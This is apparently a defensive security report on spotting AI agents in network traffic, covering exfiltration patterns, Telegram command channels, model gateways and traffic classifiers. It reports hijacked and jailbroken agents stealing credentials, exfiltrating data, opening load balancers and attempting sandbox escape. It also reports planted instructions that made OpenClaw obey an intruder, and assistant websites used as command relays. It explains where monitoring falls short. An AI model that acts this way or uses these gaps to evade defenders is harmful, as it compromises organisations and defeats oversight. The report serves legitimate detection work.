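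To find which internal client caused a strange outbound request, the defender has to match it to a client request made at about the same time. Most client requests have no matching outbound request, because the proxy answers them from stored copies. Stored copies also make affected machines harder to find, because one outbound request can deliver a bad package to hundreds of clients, none of which contacts anything new.

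### What remains visible

An intruder who sends files out through a familiar service still changes the direction and volume of traffic. Suppose a build server normally receives 3,000 megabytes a day and sends 15, or 0.5% as much. If it also uploads a 500-megabyte archive to its usual code host one day, the figure rises to about 17%. *Command & Control* recommends searching flow records for unusually large transfers. Defenders have to make the comparison separately for each destination, because an AI agent can legitimately send a lot of data to its model.

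Credentials are so small that no sensible threshold on upload volume would flag them. HiddenLayer recovered a temporary cloud credential that the agents had placed in a public repository two to three hours after it was issued, while it still worked.

The content of the traffic can help if a proxy decrypts it. The agents encrypted stolen secrets before uploading them, but HiddenLayer found that they usually only compressed the short status messages on the same channels. Some of those messages contained command names in plain language.

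EDR can show what a process did before it connected. Another of Elastic's rules, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, alerts when an AI program encodes data or splits it into pieces and then connects to an outside address, whether or not the domain is new. Approved agents compress and encode files too, so the alert is more useful when the process has also read a credential file.

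Elastic recommends using a host's role to decide which alerts to quieten. Repeated package installations are normal on a build machine but odd on a database server. A connection to an unusual destination combined with use of a stolen credential deserves attention on either machine. Elastic based this advice on public accounts of the attack and does not claim complete coverage, so its analysis doesn't test whether the rules would have caught the agents.

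### How often sanctioned agents reach new domains

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many new domains a sanctioned coding or research agent contacts in a day. The growth of Elastic's exception list suggests that agents contact new domains often enough to bother analysts, but a list of domains doesn't give a rate. Connection counts, such as those from the captures by Li and colleagues, don't show the rate either, because 200 connections can all go to one site.

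Suppose 300 developers each run an agent that contacts three domains a day that are new to that developer's laptop. A detector that flags every domain new to a laptop produces 900 alerts a day. If one in ten of those contacts is also new to the whole organisation, a detector that flags only those produces 90 alerts a day. Both are too many to investigate individually.

Before turning on any alerts, an organisation can measure how often its sanctioned agents contact new domains. It needs 60 days of EDR records that link each contacted domain to a process. The first 30 days are the baseline, and the defender counts how many new domains each agent reaches on each of the remaining days. Coding and research agents should be counted separately, because a research agent's job is to find sources it hasn't read before. Searches that run on the model provider's servers won't appear in the count.

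### Servers and developer machines

Most servers have a narrow job, so an organisation can list the destinations they need and block the rest. A payroll database, for example, may need only a backup service, an update server and a time server. The organisation can record the database's connections long enough to include monthly and quarterly tasks, check the list with the people who run the database, and then enforce it. After that, a blocked attempt is a more useful alert than a first contact, because the destination was never permitted and the connection failed.

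Hugging Face had such a list for the web addresses that its dataset software could fetch. According to Elastic, the list stopped early attempts to make the software request cloud credentials. The agents then turned to files on the worker itself, which the list did not cover.

Servers that process material from outside are harder to restrict. A link-preview service has to fetch whatever addresses users post. A dataset worker has to contact the platform that stores the datasets, and the agents put their commands on that same platform. The defender can limit what such a server may do at a permitted destination, for example by allowing it to read datasets but not to upload to a public one.

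Since the attack, OpenAI has restricted outbound access to approved destinations and monitored those connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volume. Other controls prevent workloads from opening new routes. A list of outbound destinations would not have covered everything the agents did, because on July 19 they created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, which could have let traffic in from the internet.

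A short list of allowed sites rarely lasts on a developer's machine, because developers and their agents read unfamiliar documentation, install packages and test new services. Blocking every unlisted site would create constant requests for exceptions, and approving them all would soon make the list useless.

A better option is to separate the agent from the rest of the laptop by running it in a container or virtual machine with its own outbound rules, while the developer's browser stays unrestricted. An agent that maintains one internal application may need only a code host, a package proxy and a model provider. Its first contact with any other destination is worth checking, even though the same contact from the browser would not be.

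## When does traffic to a messaging platform point to an agent?

Traffic to a messaging platform is weak evidence of an AI agent until the defender knows which program is sending it. If a program other than a chat app or browser keeps checking Telegram for new messages, it is probably waiting for instructions. It could be an agent, but it could also be ordinary malware or a bot that a developer is testing.

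### Why agents use messaging platforms

People use messaging platforms to instruct a personal agent when they're away from the computer it runs on. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, accepts messages from Telegram and WhatsApp, among others. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature called channels, which lets a developer message the agent from a phone through Telegram, Discord or iMessage. The agent works with the files on the developer's computer and replies in the same chat. If the phone is on a mobile network, the company's records contain only the computer's side of the exchange.

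Anthropic blocks channels on its Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables them, but not on individual plans. If a company on a Team or Enterprise plan has left channels off and still finds Claude Code taking instructions from Telegram, an employee may be using a personal account.

Intruders have other reasons to use these platforms. *The Detection & Response Chronicles*, a study of Telegram abuse by the security company NVISO, lists anonymity, accessibility and resilience. The intruder doesn't have to run a server that a defender could block, and the platform's domain has a good reputation. Telegram also keeps undelivered messages for up to 24 hours, according to *Working with Updates & Messages*, part of the documentation for the TelegramBots programming library. A laptop that was switched off overnight could therefore receive an intruder's commands in the morning.

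A hijacked agent can also gain such a channel. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows that instructions planted in a document could make OpenClaw accept messages from an intruder's Telegram bot.

The number of messages is a poor measure of what an agent is doing, because a short instruction can start hours of work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the operator's messages in the attack on the European telecommunications provider included "Go on" and "Stop", but it doesn't name a messaging platform.

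An intruder's agent doesn't need a messaging platform either. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a man who used Google's command-line agent to control eight computers in a dental clinic. The agent set up its own server, which the infected computers contacted every five seconds, so a search of the clinic's records for messaging traffic would have found nothing.

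### How a bot's traffic differs from a person's

A bot is an account that a program controls. On Telegram, the program sends web requests to api.telegram.org, and each request contains the name of an action, such as sending a message, and a secret token that identifies the bot. Telegram's own chat apps normally connect to other Telegram servers with a different protocol, so a DNS lookup of api.telegram.org is by itself a sign of a bot.

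Most bots receive messages by long polling. grammY's *Long Polling vs. Webhooks*, the guide to the library that OpenClaw uses, explains how this works:

1. The bot asks Telegram for new messages.
2. If there are none, Telegram holds the request open.
3. If a message arrives, Telegram answers immediately.
4. If nothing arrives within 30 seconds, the bot cancels the request and sends another.

An idle bot with these settings makes 120 requests an hour, day and night. Another library, tgbot, waits 10 seconds by default, so it makes 360 requests an hour. Telegram's default is not to wait, though Hackage's *Telegram Bot API GettingUpdates* recommends that setting only for testing. The interval between requests may help identify the library, but it doesn't show whether the program is an agent.

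An incoming message interrupts the regular polling. Suppose a bot starts requests at 0, 30 and 60 seconds and a message arrives at 72. Telegram answers the pending request at once, and the next requests start at about 72 and 102 seconds. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram* documentation, the agent by default then posts a status message and edits it repeatedly as it works. A proxy log could therefore show a burst of small uploads to Telegram, mixed with calls to a model. This burst is better evidence of an agent than the polling is, because a simple backdoor has less need to report its progress this way.

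Instead of polling, a bot can use a webhook, which has Telegram connect to the bot's server whenever a message arrives. *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook*, published by Telegram, lists the two address ranges and four ports used for these connections. A defender can search for inbound connections from those ranges, although Telegram warns that they may change. A search for beacons would miss a webhook because it produces no regular polling. But OpenClaw's *Telegram transports* explains that the agent needs a web address Telegram can reach from the internet. Office laptops rarely have one, so a defender is more likely to find polling on them.

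WhatsApp traffic is harder to interpret because the agent and a person can connect to the same destination, so the defender needs EDR to see which process made the connection. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* documentation describes a connection through WhatsApp Web, the service people use to chat in a browser. The agent joins as one of the user's linked devices and keeps a connection open. Claude Code's Discord plugin also keeps a connection open instead of polling, according to claudefa.st's *claude code channels*.

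| User of the platform | Process | Destination | Traffic when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw on Telegram, by polling | Node, which runs JavaScript programs | api.telegram.org | A request about every 30 seconds |
| OpenClaw on Telegram, by webhook | Node | The agent's own web address for incoming messages; api.telegram.org for replies | Little or none |
| OpenClaw on WhatsApp | Node | WhatsApp Web | One lasting connection |
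| Person in Telegram's app | The Telegram app | Other Telegram servers | A lasting connection |
| Person on WhatsApp Web | Browser | WhatsApp Web | One lasting connection while the page is open |

### What DTEX found on machines that ran agents

DTEX sells software that monitors employees' computers for insider threats. In April 2026 it published an advisory on agents that take instructions through Telegram and WhatsApp, according to *DTEX warns Telegram & WhatsApp AI agents risk exfiltration* (Salivio, 2026). The advisory, *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, covers OpenClaw and two related agents that run in containers, NemoClaw and NanoClaw. DTEX is mainly concerned about employees using such agents to send company files out through personal messaging accounts.

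The network activity that DTEX lists would reveal little about the messages. It includes connections to model APIs, connections to a model server and a web proxy on the same machine, and unusually heavy traffic from a single process. DTEX had to set a threshold for heavy traffic to avoid too many alerts. The published indicators do not include the connection to Telegram or WhatsApp.

Process records were more informative. They showed NemoClaw's Telegram link starting the agent over SSH and someone giving NanoClaw's container access to folders on the host. In one OpenClaw setup, the command that started the agent contained the full text of the user's instruction.

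That text won't always be available. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the Telegram connection runs inside the agent's main process, so a message may reach the agent without a new command for EDR to record. DTEX found that OpenClaw can run as one long-lived process that starts few others and leaves fewer traces. Agents in containers were sometimes easier to detect, even though DTEX's software couldn't see inside the containers, because the programs that managed them ran on the host.

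DTEX collected all of this, including the network activity, with its own endpoint software, so the advisory doesn't show what a separate network sensor would detect. The advisory is useful as a list of places to look, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and DTEX acknowledges that its test environments were not exhaustive.

### The same traffic from ordinary malware

Since the beginning of October 2025, NVISO's security operations centre has identified four intrusion attempts that abused Telegram. NVISO doesn't describe them individually or attribute any to an AI agent. Its examples, which include campaigns analysed by other companies, show ordinary malware using the same bot interface that an agent uses.

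Malware also communicates through Telegram. DeerStealer, which steals data, was disguised as a Chrome update and sent a Telegram message when it started. Raven Stealer packed stolen data into an archive and uploaded it through a bot. A booby-trapped copy of a tool for building malware polled a Telegram bot for commands, just as OpenClaw polls for instructions. SC Media's *Telegram API exploited by new Golang backdoor* quotes researchers at the security company Netskope on a similar program, which ran PowerShell commands received through Telegram. The researchers found it very difficult to distinguish such traffic from normal use of Telegram's API.

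Large uploads don't show whether the traffic comes from an agent either, because agents can also send files, but the uploads can still leave a recognisable pattern. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* gives a limit of 50 megabytes for each file a bot sends, so a bot would need at least eight uploads to send a 400-megabyte archive.

NVISO publishes several searches for defenders. One looks for any process other than a common browser that contacts api.telegram.org. Another looks for command shells, script programs and curl, because malware often uses them. A third checks web logs for the full address of a bot request, which requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The table applies the searches to an agent and to three of NVISO's examples.

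| Source of the traffic | Process | Non-browser search | Shell, script and curl search | Full-address search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, by polling | Node | Match | No match | Match |
| DeerStealer | curl | Match | Match | Match |
| Raven Stealer | curl | Match | Match | Match |
| A fake CAPTCHA page that reports its visitors | The visitor's browser | No match | No match | Match |

The non-browser search finds OpenClaw and both stealers, so a match alone doesn't distinguish an agent from malware. The process name can help, but an agent can also run curl, in which case the process name is just "curl".

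When a message arrives, a simple backdoor runs the command it contains, whereas an agent first sends the message to a model. If the same program polls Telegram, calls a model and then starts commands or reads files, it is probably an agent. Polling Telegram and calling a model are not enough to identify one, because a customer-service chatbot may do both without being able to do anything on the machine.

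### How much the traffic means on different machines

Traffic to a messaging platform points most strongly to an agent when a database server contacts a bot interface, such as Telegram's, because people don't chat on database servers and the database doesn't need a messaging platform to store data. The main harmless explanation is an administrator's script that reports failed backups, so an analyst would need to check whether the server's role includes sending such reports.

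Even then, the script only needs to send messages. If a proxy log shows the server requesting messages, the program can receive commands, which a backup script doesn't need to do. Timing helps even without decryption, because a report is normally a short connection after a backup, while polling continues all day. If nobody can explain the traffic, the defender should treat it as a likely intrusion before establishing whether an agent is involved. NVISO recommends blocking api.telegram.org wherever the business doesn't need it, which is usually easy on a database server.

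The same connection from a developer's laptop is more ambiguous. It could come from a personal agent, a bot the developer is building for a customer, or malware. The defender should find out which process made the connection. Node running OpenClaw's files points to an agent. With Claude Code, the process is probably Bun, the program that runs Anthropic's channel plugins, so the defender should also check which program started it. An unfamiliar program that arrived with a browser update points to malware.

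Sattler, Brook and Winchester, in *Hunting for malicious OpenClaw AI in the modern enterprise*, recommend searching process names for OpenClaw and its former names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. They then look for an agent process that reads a credential file before curl or a similar tool contacts an outside site. They also consider who uses the laptop, since an agent on a lead engineer's laptop may have access to production systems that an agent on a marketing intern's doesn't.

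Finding an agent on the laptop doesn't show who is instructing it. OpenClaw's settings list the Telegram accounts that may send it messages, so the defender can ask the developer about any unfamiliar account or bot. Telegram lets only one program at a time poll for messages with a given token. If OpenClaw's log shows repeated conflicts, another program is using the token. It may be a forgotten copy of the agent, or someone may have stolen the token.

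Traffic to a company-wide chat tool with approved bots reveals the least about whether an agent is present, because every employee's laptop connects to the tool throughout the day, and so do the bots. Some bots run on a vendor's servers, so their traffic never crosses the company's network. An employee may also connect an unapproved agent to the approved tool, and the destination would look normal.

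The defender therefore needs to know which account is active. If the company's plan includes an audit log for the platform, the defender can use it to see who installed a bot and where its token is being used. A new bot with permission to read private conversations is worth checking, and so is an approved bot's token that appears at an unfamiliar address. Defenders could have looked in the same log for the stolen messaging tokens that agents tested in the attack on Hugging Face.

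## What do connections to model APIs and agent gateways reveal?

A program that connects to a model API is probably querying a language model, but the connection doesn't show whether the program can act on the answers or who controls it. The connection is good evidence of a problem if it comes from a server that has no use for a model, but it is ordinary on a developer's laptop. Gateway traffic is harder to interpret because "gateway" can mean three different services.

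### The path of a request

A control gateway passes a user's instructions to an agent. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people often instruct through chat apps, includes a control gateway that listens on TCP port 18789 by default. A model gateway relays requests from agents to model providers. A company can run its own model gateway with software such as LiteLLM or use a hosted one, such as Cloudflare's. A tool gateway relays calls to tools, often through MCP.

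Suppose a company runs each gateway on its own server, and a developer asks OpenClaw why last night's invoices failed:

1. The developer's laptop sends the question to the OpenClaw server on port 18789.
2. The OpenClaw server sends a request to the model gateway.
3. The model gateway forwards the request to a provider, and the model replies with a call to the invoice database.
4. The OpenClaw server sends that call to the tool gateway.
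5. The tool gateway logs in to the database and returns the result.

The agent then sends the result to the model, and the process continues until the model has an answer. Flow records would show the OpenClaw server connecting to only two internal machines, and not to the model provider or the database, even though it uses both. If the developer ran all of this on one laptop, only the connections to the provider and the database would cross the network.

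A local model server, such as Ollama, answers requests itself instead of forwarding them. Its default port is 11434.

| Service | What connects to it | What it connects to | What a network sensor can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control gateway | A user's browser or app | Models and tools | Connections to port 18789, if it accepts them from other machines |
| Model gateway | Agents and other programs | Model providers | Many internal clients on one side, a few providers on the other |
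| Tool gateway | Agents | Databases, internal APIs and MCP servers | One machine that contacts many internal systems |
| Local model server | Agents and other programs | A model registry, for downloads | Connections to port 11434 from other machines; very large downloads |

A tool gateway has a high fan-out by design, but some tool calls create no network connection. Canale and Soulis explain that an agent can start an MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly.

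### Ports and loopback connections

A port number is weak evidence because any program can listen on port 18789 or 11434, and an administrator can move OpenClaw or Ollama to another port. Canale and Soulis tested their detector by putting a simple web server on Ollama's port to imitate a local model, and the detector reported it as a model server.

A defender who is allowed to scan the network can ask a service for its list of models, but the answer may not show whether the service is a plain model server or an agent with access to tools. OpenClaw also accepts these requests, on the same port as its control traffic.

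Network sensors often can't record connections to an agent gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway normally accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. These loopback connections never leave the machine, so only software running there, such as EDR, can record them. In a container, OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default, so other containers on the same network may be able to reach it.

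A proxy or VPN can also hide the port. If a web proxy on the same server passes requests to OpenClaw, flow records show clients connecting to the proxy's port, usually 443. The proxy then connects to OpenClaw over loopback.

OpenClaw can announce itself through multicast DNS, a protocol that devices use to find each other on a local network. The announcement includes the gateway's port, so it can reveal a gateway that uses a port other than 18789. The feature starts automatically on Macs but is off by default elsewhere, and the announcements normally stay within one network segment.

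DNS logs cover more machines. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes a dashboard that finds the agent through lookups of openclaw.ai. But visiting the project's website causes the same lookup, so the defender needs to check whether the program is installed. Sattler and colleagues warn that searching for every OpenClaw instance produces too much noise. They suggest listing the skills (add-on packages) on all the agents and looking first at those that appear on only one machine. That list comes from the machines, not from network records.

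### Calls to hosted models

How strong a model call is as evidence depends mostly on the machine's role. A payroll database has no need for a language model, so a connection from it to a model provider deserves an immediate check. The cause may be harmless, such as a software update that added an AI feature or a script that an administrator left running.

Some servers call models as part of their normal operation. A help-desk server may use one to sort tickets, and Hugging Face's security team uses one to sort alerts. An organisation can list the servers that are expected to call a model and alert on calls from any others.

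This approach doesn't work on developers' laptops. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's survey in which 43% of nearly 10,000 developer environments ran two or more AI coding tools. Elastic says its detection rule for connections to common model endpoints is useful for learning what legitimate model traffic looks like, but not for flagging malicious command-and-control traffic by itself. It recommends using the rule for context when the same machine also triggers an alert for an unusual domain.

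A web proxy that decrypts traffic can provide better evidence, because a request to a model provider normally includes an API key. If the key doesn't belong to the company, the caller may be an employee with a personal account or an intruder's program. Either is worth checking, but an employee is a much less likely explanation when the request comes from a server.

### Malware that queries a model

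Some malware already calls models while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several examples, including PROMPTFLUX, a script that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version asks for a complete rewrite every hour. That would add at least 24 requests a day to a laptop's traffic, and a coding agent can make that many while fixing one bug.

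PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to shared network folders, so a defender might see it in file-server records. Google found it in June 2025 and judged it experimental. In the sample Google examined, the developer had disabled the function that replaces the program's code. Google said in November 2025 that the malware couldn't yet compromise a network or device.

PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence of a real threat, because Google observed the Russian state-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine. It queries a model hosted through Hugging Face for commands that collect documents and system information, then runs them. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. On the network, the model calls would look like a developer trying out a model on Hugging Face, but PROMPTSTEAL also sends the stolen data to the attackers' own server. A first-seen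 alert for that server might be more useful than an alert for the model calls.

Neither program is clearly an AI agent. According to Google, PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands blindly and doesn't return the results to the model to decide the next step.

Google also observed attackers using QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' credentials and uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more. The resulting model calls would come from an approved program and probably use the victim's own account, so checking the API key wouldn't help. EDR might show that an unfamiliar program started the AI tool.

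### Web assistants as relays

An intruder's program can also communicate through an AI assistant's website without using a model API. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) showed that the web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot could act as C2 relays. The program on the infected machine asked the assistant to read a page the researchers controlled. The request carried data out, and the assistant's reply contained a command from the page.

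The company's DNS and proxy logs would show only a visit to the assistant's website, because the assistant's own servers fetched the page from the researchers' site. A search for first-seen destinations would therefore miss that site. The method needed no API key or account, so the provider had none to revoke.

Check Point demonstrated this but had not observed it in an attack, and reported it to Microsoft and xAI. The assistant didn't have to decide anything, so the traffic would not be evidence of an AI agent. On a server, the defence is fairly simple, because almost no server needs to open a consumer chat site. On a laptop, EDR can show whether a program other than the user's browser opened the site, as Check Point's test program did with a hidden browser window.

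### A test of detecting unsanctioned agents

Canale and Soulis tested how well a detector could find unsanctioned agents on a Windows machine by combining connections to models with other evidence. They sorted agents and related software into nine classes, from commercial coding assistants to home-made scripts and the gateways that serve them. They also identified six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, running processes, network connections, installation record, settings and history.

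Claude Code left all six kinds of trace on the test machine, but a home-made Python agent left only a connection to a model and a command shell. An inventory of installed software would therefore have missed the Python agent.

The open-source program Agent Detector is designed to run every hour and compare the machine's connections with a list of 184 entries for model providers, relays and similar services. It reports a probable agent if a program other than a browser is connected to one of these services and has also started a shell, directly or through another program. It then shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, which the user has to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

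The researchers wrote 12 small agents that imitated real ones. Most contacted a model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. The researchers also ran nine harmless workloads, including three copies of the agents that contacted an ordinary service, such as a package index, instead of a model. They repeated the test five times and counted a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most runs.

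| Detection method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two rules that did not use the destination flagged all three copies, along with a routine package installation. A copy behaves exactly like the original agent, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the destination is a model service.

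Agent Detector would work less well in practice than its perfect score suggests, because the researchers corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test. Before one of those corrections, it flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting that specifies the address programs use for model calls. A developer who pointed that setting at their company's model gateway could have triggered the same false alarm with any script that ran commands.

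The sample is also small. Even if the nine harmless workloads had been chosen at random from ordinary work, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 34%.

Timing was also a problem because the detector checked the agents within seconds of their start. In a separate test, the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that opened and closed its connections, and detected it 15 times. They also ran agents that kept one connection open to providers on shared addresses. An hourly scan would usually miss them because Windows stores a DNS lookup for only a few minutes. Anthropic's API has its own address range, so the detector could recognise connections to it without a recent lookup.

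The detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay and one that ran for only five seconds. The tests show which kinds of evidence work, but they all used imitation agents on one workstation, so they don't measure how often the detector would succeed across a company. Continuous records from EDR or Sysmon would avoid some of the timing problems, though an unlisted relay would still be hard to identify.

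### Scans for exposed gateways

Attackers also look for other organisations' gateways. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these in 11 days. Their requests targeted at least 73 model endpoints and used both OpenAI and Google formats.

The messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", sent 32,716 times, and others asked how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the senders wanted to see which model would answer so they could find misconfigured proxies with access to commercial models. Both addresses also had a long record of attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities. The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* reports that another company, Defused, had seen similar requests on several types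 of decoy a day earlier.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* concludes that the targets were gateways, proxies and agents that companies run themselves, not the model providers. The decoys could show what the senders were looking for, but not whether they broke into any real gateway.

A separate campaign tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, partly by sending Ollama requests that contained a false model registry address. GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably behind it, while Zenity Labs considers attackers more likely. Researchers and attackers both use the tools involved, so the tools don't show which group was responsible. An Ollama server that contacts an unfamiliar domain soon after receiving such a request has probably carried it out.

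### An internal host that probes gateways

An internal machine that probes gateways is much more suspicious than one that uses a gateway. A sanctioned agent gets the gateway's address, a key and usually a model name from its settings, so it has little reason to search for them.

| | A host that uses a gateway | A host that probes gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | One or two, from its settings | Many, or one that its settings don't contain |
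| Models requested | A few | Dozens, often from competing providers |
| Credential | Valid | Missing, guessed or stolen |
| Result | Most requests succeed | Many requests fail |
| Messages | Related to a task | Short test questions |

Suppose a laptop tries port 11434 on 200 office machines, and only three of them run an Ollama server that accepts outside connections. Most attempts fail, so the sequential test for scanning would probably raise an alarm within a few contacts. If the laptop instead requests 73 different models from one model gateway, its fan-out is one, network records show only successful connections, and the evidence would be in the gateway's own log.

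This activity can also be harmless. A vulnerability scanner may check the same ports, and a monitoring program may regularly test every model behind a gateway. These programs usually run on known machines, so a defender can make exceptions for them. Zenity Labs advises against searching only for the test questions that GreyNoise recorded, since ordinary users ask similar questions.

GreyNoise and Zenity Labs describe probes from the internet, not from inside a company. Internal probes may be a stronger sign, but that inference is based on how legitimate clients get their settings, and neither company measured how often it would be right. An intruder would still have a reason to look for model servers inside the victim's network, because an agent could use them for its reasoning. The agent that Symantec captured used other people's exposed model servers this way.

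### What a gateway records and what it hides

A gateway lets defenders record every model request or tool call in one place. If each agent has its own key, the log is much more informative than a flow record because it can show which agent made a request, which model answered and which tool the agent called next.

A model gateway also makes direct calls to providers easier to detect. Once all approved agents use the gateway, the company can block other machines from contacting model providers directly and treat each blocked attempt as a warning, as it can with a package proxy. The block is necessary because a user can redirect most agents by changing one setting, as Canale and Soulis note.

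An intruder could change that setting too. If an agent keeps working but its requests disappear from the gateway's log, the defender should check where the agent is now sending them. Elastic has a rule that alerts when an unusual process modifies an AI program's configuration file.

However, a gateway makes many agents look like one source to sensors beyond it. Suppose 200 agents each send 300 requests a day through a model gateway. If an intruder hijacks one and doubles its activity, the total rises by 0.5%, from 60,000 to 60,300. The change would be obvious in that agent's history but hard to notice in the combined traffic to the provider. A tool gateway causes the same problem in a database's log.

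The gateway's log can also have this gap if all the agents share a key. Hosted agent platforms may also leave out the user's IP address. Zenity Labs found that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore didn't record it automatically and that logs from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry showed 0.0.0.0 by default. Zenity recommends recording the address where users connect and passing it along with each request.

A gateway is also a valuable target because it holds credentials for the services behind it. OpenClaw's documentation warns that anyone with the gateway's shared token or password has full operator access, even if they request narrower permissions. CrowdStrike warns that an intruder could use a hijacked agent's access to move through a company's systems. If the intruder controls a tool gateway, the gateway's connections to databases may look normal because it already contacts them every day.

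Defenders should monitor access to the gateway itself, including administrator logins, new keys and changes to its list of tools. A separate key for each agent lets the company cut off one agent during an incident without stopping the others.

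## Can traffic show that an agent, rather than a person or a script, is behind it?

Traffic can suggest that an agent is present, but it rarely rules out a script or a person. Classifiers can infer a good deal about known agents from encrypted packets, but the main studies compared agents or models with one another, not with people or scripts. An intruder's commands are usually better evidence than the connections, though even the commands may not distinguish an intruder's agent from an authorised one.

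### From packets to features

Encryption hides the content of a packet but not its size, direction or timing. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, needs these facts as numbers, called features. Take an invented exchange of six packets between a laptop and a model provider:

| Time, in seconds | Direction | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | To the provider | 1,400 |
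| 0.01 | To the provider | 900 |
| 0.80 | To the laptop | 200 |
| 0.83 | To the laptop | 210 |
| 0.86 | To the laptop | 190 |
| 4.20 | To the provider | 1,400 |

A flow record would reduce this exchange to 3,700 bytes sent, 600 received and a duration of 4.2 seconds. One-second time slices keep more of the pattern by showing five packets in the first second, none in the next three and one in the fifth. Another method groups consecutive packets travelling in the same direction into bursts. This gives three bursts of 2,300, 600 and 1,400 bytes, and the gaps between them show how long each side waited.

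In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe AgentPrint, a system that counts the packets and bytes in time slices of several lengths and passes the counts to a neural network. AgentPrint identified which of 50 hosted agents a user was talking to, with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of relevant cases it finds. When the researchers added agents that the neural network had not seen in training, the median F1 stayed above 0.80.

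These scores depend on how people use the agents. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main functions, because other prompts often produced generic exchanges with little to identify the agent. AgentPrint examined only the traffic between the user and the agent's service, whereas the victim of an attack would see the traffic between the agent and its target.

This kind of monitoring also reduces people's privacy. The researchers guessed the occupational groups of 49 volunteers from the agents they used, and the right group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time.

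### Why flow records lose most of the pattern

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested which features of encrypted traffic are most useful for identifying the language model that produced it. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each, and trained a classifier on the traffic. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with different groups of features.

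| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% |
| Bursts only | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes only | 87.8% |
| Timing only | 66.5% |
| Transmission rates only | 47.8% |
| Total volume and direction only | 30.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% |

(The paper's abstract gives a higher overall figure, 97.7%.)

A basic flow record holds little more than the traffic's volume, direction and average rate, so a defender who keeps only such records loses most of the information that made these models recognisable. Measuring bursts requires a packet capture or a sensor that calculates them before discarding the packets.

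The models ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifier always had to choose one of the ten. Its accuracy was still 92.2% with 20 models. But in another test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the task about 83% of the time when trained on teams organised the same way. Some teams were coordinated by a central planner, while in others the agents talked directly to each other. When the classifier was trained on one of these kinds of team and tested on the other, its accuracy was only 52%. A classifier trained on one company's agents might similarly fail on an intruder's, even if both used the same model.

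### ANT and the malicious tasks that classifiers missed

The ANT dataset is closer to what a defender faces because it includes the agents' tool traffic and some malicious tasks. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with five models on two cloud servers. Each task had its own virtual network, so packets from simultaneous tasks didn't mix.

The researchers matched the traffic to the agents' logs and labelled it at three levels:

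- **Risk:** whether the whole run was malicious or harmless.
- **Scenario:** which of five kinds of work the run involved, such as answering general questions or operating web applications.
- **Behaviour primitive:** what the agent was doing in a single step, such as searching or creating code. There were 47 groups of these.

A language model wrote the step labels from the agents' logs, and the researchers reviewed a sample of 2,000.

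The team then tested 13 existing methods. Five classify encrypted connections one at a time. The other eight examine a whole run and come from research on website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site someone is visiting from traffic patterns. The researchers hid the IP addresses so that a classifier couldn't memorise destinations. A real defender would have the addresses and might do better with them.

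All 13 methods judged risk with more than 90% accuracy, but this figure is misleading. The test contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have scored over 90%. Converted to counts, some of the paper's results look like this:

| Method | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
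| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, and which runs they missed depended on the task. Some agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable web application, some wrote code for known attack techniques, and others tried to escape a Python sandbox. Four of the methods that classify single connections caught nearly all the web attacks and none of the other malicious runs.

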